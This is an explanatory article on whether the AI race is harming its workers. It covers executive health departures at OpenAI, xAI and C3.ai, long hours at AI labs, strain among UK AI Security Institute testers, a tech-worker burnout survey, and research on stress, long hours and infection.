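Greg Yang, a cofounder of xAI, moved to an informal advisory role in January 2026 after doctors diagnosed him with Lyme disease, a tick-borne bacterial infection. He said he sometimes slept 12 hours a day and still did not recover. In his announcement, he wrote that he had probably caught the infection long before, but noticed symptoms only after he had pushed himself hard at xAI and weakened his immune system. Of the four leaders, Yang complained most directly about overwork, but this is his own theory of his illness, and a patient can't easily tell whether exhaustion let an infection flare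 up or the infection caused the exhaustion.

Tom Siebel founded C3.ai, which sells AI software to large organizations. He stepped down as chief executive in 2025 because an autoimmune disease had damaged his eyesight. He took the job back in May 2026, telling CNBC that the company's results had been unacceptable, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Person | Position | What happened | Stated illness | Link with work |
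|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | OpenAI's second most senior executive | Medical leave from April 2026, part-time adviser from July | POTS | She put off treatment to keep working |
| Kate Rouch | Chief marketing officer of OpenAI | Stepped down in April 2026 | Cancer | None reported |
| Greg Yang | Cofounder of xAI | Informal adviser from January 2026 | Lyme disease | He thought hard work had brought out the symptoms |
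| Tom Siebel | Founder and chief executive of C3.ai | Resigned as chief executive in 2025, returned in May 2026 | Autoimmune disease affecting his eyesight | None reported |

### Whether the race is making people ill

According to IT之家's summary, Business Insider argued two days after Weng's announcement that the technology industry has spent several years telling people to be "hardcore" and to work in "founder mode", in which founders involve themselves in every detail of their companies. Executives are now worn out, it said, which ought to make the industry reconsider, but the industry won't because trillions of dollars are at stake and everyone believes that slowing down means losing.

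The four cases are poor evidence that the AI race is making its leaders ill. Lyme disease is spread by ticks, and Simo had POTS before ChatGPT existed. Nobody has offered a reason to think that Rouch's cancer or Siebel's autoimmune disease came from their jobs. Siebel's company, C3.ai, sells software to businesses and does not compete with OpenAI or xAI to build the most advanced models.

Four is also not obviously a large number. As an invented example, if AI companies had 300 cofounders and senior executives in total, and 1% of them became ill enough to give up their jobs each year, one would expect four or five such departures over the roughly 18 months these cases cover, even if the work made nobody ill. Nobody has published the real figures. Some executives who leave because of illness must also cite only "personal reasons", so the true count could be higher than four, and the expected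 number could be higher too.

Business Insider also observed, and The Next Web repeated, that the people who leave tend to be one level below the top, while the chief executives stay. There are far fewer chief executives than people just below them, so this pattern doesn't necessarily show who bears more strain. With a dozen chief executives and the same invented rate of 1% a year, one would step down about every eight years. Siebel was a chief executive who did step down, and his case suggests that someone who founded and ran a company may find it easier to get the job back than someone one level below.

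It is easier to support the narrower claim that working this way can keep people from getting medical care, even if it doesn't make them ill. Simo had an illness that she could live with for years, and then a job that she felt left no time for tests and treatment. This can happen even when the employer isn't harsh. Facebook offered her a year off, and she turned it down.

### How long people in AI work

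The Next Web reports that some AI teams in Silicon Valley work "996" schedules, meaning 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, for a total of 72 hours. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time before major releases, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). Ninety hours is nearly 13 hours a day with no day off. These are two of the biggest labs, so joining an established company doesn't guarantee shorter hours.

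Startups advertise their hours more openly. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, collected examples. Lovable, which makes an AI app builder, warned applicants to expect "long hours, high pace". The chief executive of Replit, another coding company, posted photos of the whole team in the office at midnight. An engineer at xAI wrote that the team was "grinding in the office day and night".

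Most of these examples come from people who were proud of their long hours or were trying to attract recruits who would be. They may be exaggerating, and a photograph taken one midnight doesn't show how late people usually work. These examples don't establish how many hours the typical AI researcher works. Someone would need to survey a whole lab or look at its records to find out.

### Strain among the people who test AI

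On September 22, 2026, the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute had taken leave or sought professional counseling for mental health problems. The institute is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. According to the Korean newspaper 전자신문, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the problems came from the intense testing before each new model's release and from watching the technology spread faster than they had expected while its abilities rose sharply.

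The first explanation is workload. If companies decide when to release models, the institute has to fit its tests around their schedules, so pressure from the race could reach government employees who own no shares in any of the companies. The second is the subject matter, and has little to do with hours. Someone who tests whether a model can help with a serious attack could work a 40-hour week and still find it hard to stop thinking about the subject in the evening. The Korean headline in 전자신문 mentions developers going on sick leave and quitting, and includes the question of whether "we" are making a monster.

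This is better evidence of work-related strain than the four executives' illnesses, because the people who spoke to the newspaper connected the problems to the work itself. But the newspaper reported only "several" cases and gave no rate, so the institute's staff could be having more trouble than other civil servants in demanding jobs, or about the same amount.

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether academia is a good comparison for the field's mental health problems. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem seem*, one participant suggested that much of the trouble could come from ordinary features of the job that universities have long dealt with. If so, ordinary, well-tested remedies might help. Another replied that academia is a bad comparison because young academics face low pay, insecure work and too few jobs,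 whereas AI safety is well funded. On that view, poor mental health in the field would need some other explanation, and the subject matter is an obvious candidate.

### The survey of technology workers

The broadest recent data come from *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, a survey of 5,920 people in the technology industry published on July 7, 2026 (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026). Noam Segal, who has led research teams at Airbnb, Meta and Figma, ran it with Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a popular newsletter on product management. They reported that 55.7% of working respondents were at least "moderately" burned out, up from 44.7% a year before, and that 26.2% were "very" or "completely" burned out.

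Huxiu's Chinese write-up of a podcast about the survey gives the figure as 54.7%, which is probably a mistake. The podcast's own page, Lenny's Newsletter's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026), gives an increase of 11 points, which fits 55.7%.

Respondents mostly worried that AI would bring them more work. Asked how it would affect their careers, 51% feared having to do more for the same pay and 46% feared getting stuck at a pace they could not keep up. Only 22% feared losing their jobs to it. One wrote that AI "helps with the toil" but also makes it possible to do more toil. But the best predictor of burnout was how effective people thought their manager was, not AI or the size of the company.

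Founders were less burned out than most. Of those who answered, 47% were at least moderately burned out and 18% very or completely so. Segal and Rachitsky think the most likely reason is that founders have more control over their work than anyone else. Burnout also rose with company size, from 42% at firms of up to ten people, but leveled off among the largest. Founders' lower burnout may explain part of that rise, since a firm of ten people is likely to have two or three founders.

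There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding, which seems at first to contradict the idea that being a startup cofounder is especially hard on people.

The survey's main limitation is its sample, which Segal and Rachitsky drew from the newsletter's audience. The results are based on 5,332 respondents with jobs. According to the survey's method note, 46.9% of them were product managers, only 12.6% were engineers, and 3.2%, or about 170 people, were researchers. Most of the researchers probably study how customers use a product, since Segal describes the group's worries in those terms. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about people who train AI models.

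The respondents also chose to take part. Exhausted people may have been too busy to respond, or may have welcomed the chance to complain. Because the sample wasn't random, the margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points that more than 5,000 answers would normally give doesn't apply.

The comparison between years has a similar weakness. More than 8,200 people answered the first survey, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How tech workers really feel about work right now* (2025), so the 2026 group was much smaller and must have included many different people. The 11-point increase is too big to be random error, but it could be partly due to a change in who answered. This is hard to check because Segal and Rachitsky did not collect data on age, length of service or country in 2026.

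Segal and Rachitsky point out that their figure for founders covers only current founders, so it leaves out those whose companies failed. It also leaves out those who left a company that survived. If exhausted founders are more likely to leave, the remaining ones will look healthier than founders as a whole. Founders and executives together made up 9.1% of the working sample, or about 485 people, so the random error on their 47% is between four and five percentage points. A founder with a small, profitable software business also has a very different job from one who has to raise billions of dollars to train AI models.

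### What doctors found in founders

Stephan and Roesler (2010), in *Health of Entrepreneurs Versus Employees in a National Representative Sample*, avoided the worst of these sampling problems. They used a German national health survey whose organizers had chosen people to represent the whole population instead of relying on volunteers. The sample included 149 entrepreneurs. Participants reported how they felt, had medical examinations, and took part in structured interviews used to diagnose mental disorders.

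The entrepreneurs were healthier than the employees, with fewer physical illnesses and mental disorders overall, lower blood pressure and a greater sense of well-being. Stephan and Roesler explained this with a theory of work stress which holds that high demands do the most harm when people have little control over how to meet them. Entrepreneurs face high demands but have a lot of control. Segal and Rachitsky gave much the same explanation 16 years later.

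Other explanations are possible. Healthy people may be more likely to start a business, and those who become ill may give it up, as with the technology founders. Stephan and Roesler measured everyone only once, so they could not follow people from before they became entrepreneurs. Their entrepreneurs were also ordinary self-employed Germans, and probably few of them lived like an AI founder.

Control is still a useful idea here because cofounders don't always have much of it. A shop owner can close early, but a cofounder's schedule at a heavily funded startup can depend on investors, colleagues, rivals' release dates and perhaps a chief executive with a majority of the board's votes.

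### Long hours, stroke and heart disease

Researchers know more about the health effects of long hours than about the health of founders. AEI's *When human fatigue becomes AI's weakest link* cites an analysis of 37 studies that linked working more than 55 hours a week to a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of heart attack. The percentages match estimates that the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization published in 2021, which used people working 35 to 40 hours a week as the comparison group. Those estimates drew on 37 studies of heart disease and 22 of stroke, and the 17% was for deaths from heart disease rather than heart attacks.

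These are increases in relative risk, so their effect on any one person depends on that person's initial risk. If 10 out of 10,000 people in an age group would have a stroke in a given year, a 35% increase raises that number to 13 or 14. An increase of that size is important for a whole country's health but makes little difference to a healthy 35-year-old researcher.

The studies were also observational. People who work 55 hours a week may differ from people who work less in income, smoking or type of job, and researchers can adjust for such differences only as far as they have measured them. The estimates don't cover working 90 hours a week for a few weeks, which differs from working 55 for years. More importantly, none of the four executives left because of a stroke or heart disease.

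### Stress and infection

Cohen, Tyrrell and Smith's *Psychological Stress and Susceptibility to the Common Cold* (1991), the classic experiment on stress and infection, tested whether people under stress are more likely to fall ill when exposed to a virus. Ordinary surveys can't settle this, because stressed people may also encounter more viruses, for example by traveling more, so the researchers gave people the virus directly.

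Their volunteers were healthy adults who stayed at a British government research unit that studied colds. Each volunteer first answered questions about stressful events in the past year, negative emotions, and how far life's demands seemed to exceed their ability to cope. The researchers combined the answers into one stress score. They then gave 394 people nose drops containing one of five respiratory viruses, gave another 26 people salt water drops, and kept everyone in quarantine to see who became infected and who developed a cold.

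An infection is a different outcome from a cold, because many people carry a virus without symptoms. As stress increased from the lowest levels to the highest, the share of people infected rose from about 74% to about 90%, and the share with a cold rose from about 27% to about 47%. The pattern was similar for all five viruses and remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, smoking, drinking, exercise, diet, sleep quality and the antibodies that people already had.

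The experiment controlled volunteers' exposure to viruses but not their stress, because it would be unethical to put people through a year of severe stress. Some unmeasured trait could therefore make people both more stressed and easier to infect. More than half of the most stressed volunteers also did not catch a cold, so high stress was far from a sure predictor of illness for any individual.

In a 1998 study, Cohen and colleagues looked at which kinds of stress matter. Instead of using questionnaires, they interviewed 276 volunteers in detail about events in their lives, then gave them a cold virus. Severe stress that had lasted less than a month didn't affect the risk of a cold, but stress that had lasted a month or longer raised it substantially. The main sources were long conflicts with family or friends and, among work-related stresses, unemployment or underemployment.

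In a 2012 paper, Cohen and colleagues proposed a way that long-lasting stress could make people more prone to colds. Under stress, the body releases cortisol, a hormone that normally limits inflammation. In people with long-lasting stress, immune cells responded less to cortisol, and people whose cells responded less were more likely to develop a cold after exposure to a virus. Inflammation causes many cold symptoms, so the body may be fighting the virus well enough but failing to limit the inflammation.

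Lost sleep may link long hours to illness more directly. In 2015 Prather and colleagues used wrist sensors to measure the sleep of 164 volunteers for a week, then gave them a cold virus. The odds of catching a cold were about 4.5 times as high for those who slept less than five hours a night as for those who slept more than seven. The 1991 experiment found that sleep quality did not explain the effect of stress, but it relied on people's own reports of their sleep.

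Most of these experiments involved Cohen, partly because few laboratories can infect volunteers and keep them in quarantine. Studies that followed people in ordinary life provide wider support for a link between stress and infection. In 2010, Pedersen, Zachariae and Bovbjerg combined 27 studies that measured stress and then recorded colds and similar infections. They found an average correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so differences in stress accounted for roughly 4% of the differences in who fell ill, leaving the rest to other factors such as exposure, existing immunity and luck.

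All of this research concerns colds and similar infections. It makes Yang's belief that strain can weaken the body's defenses reasonable in general. But Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that behaves very differently from a cold, and no one has run a comparable experiment with it. These studies also have no bearing on what caused Rouch's cancer, Siebel's autoimmune disease or Simo's POTS.
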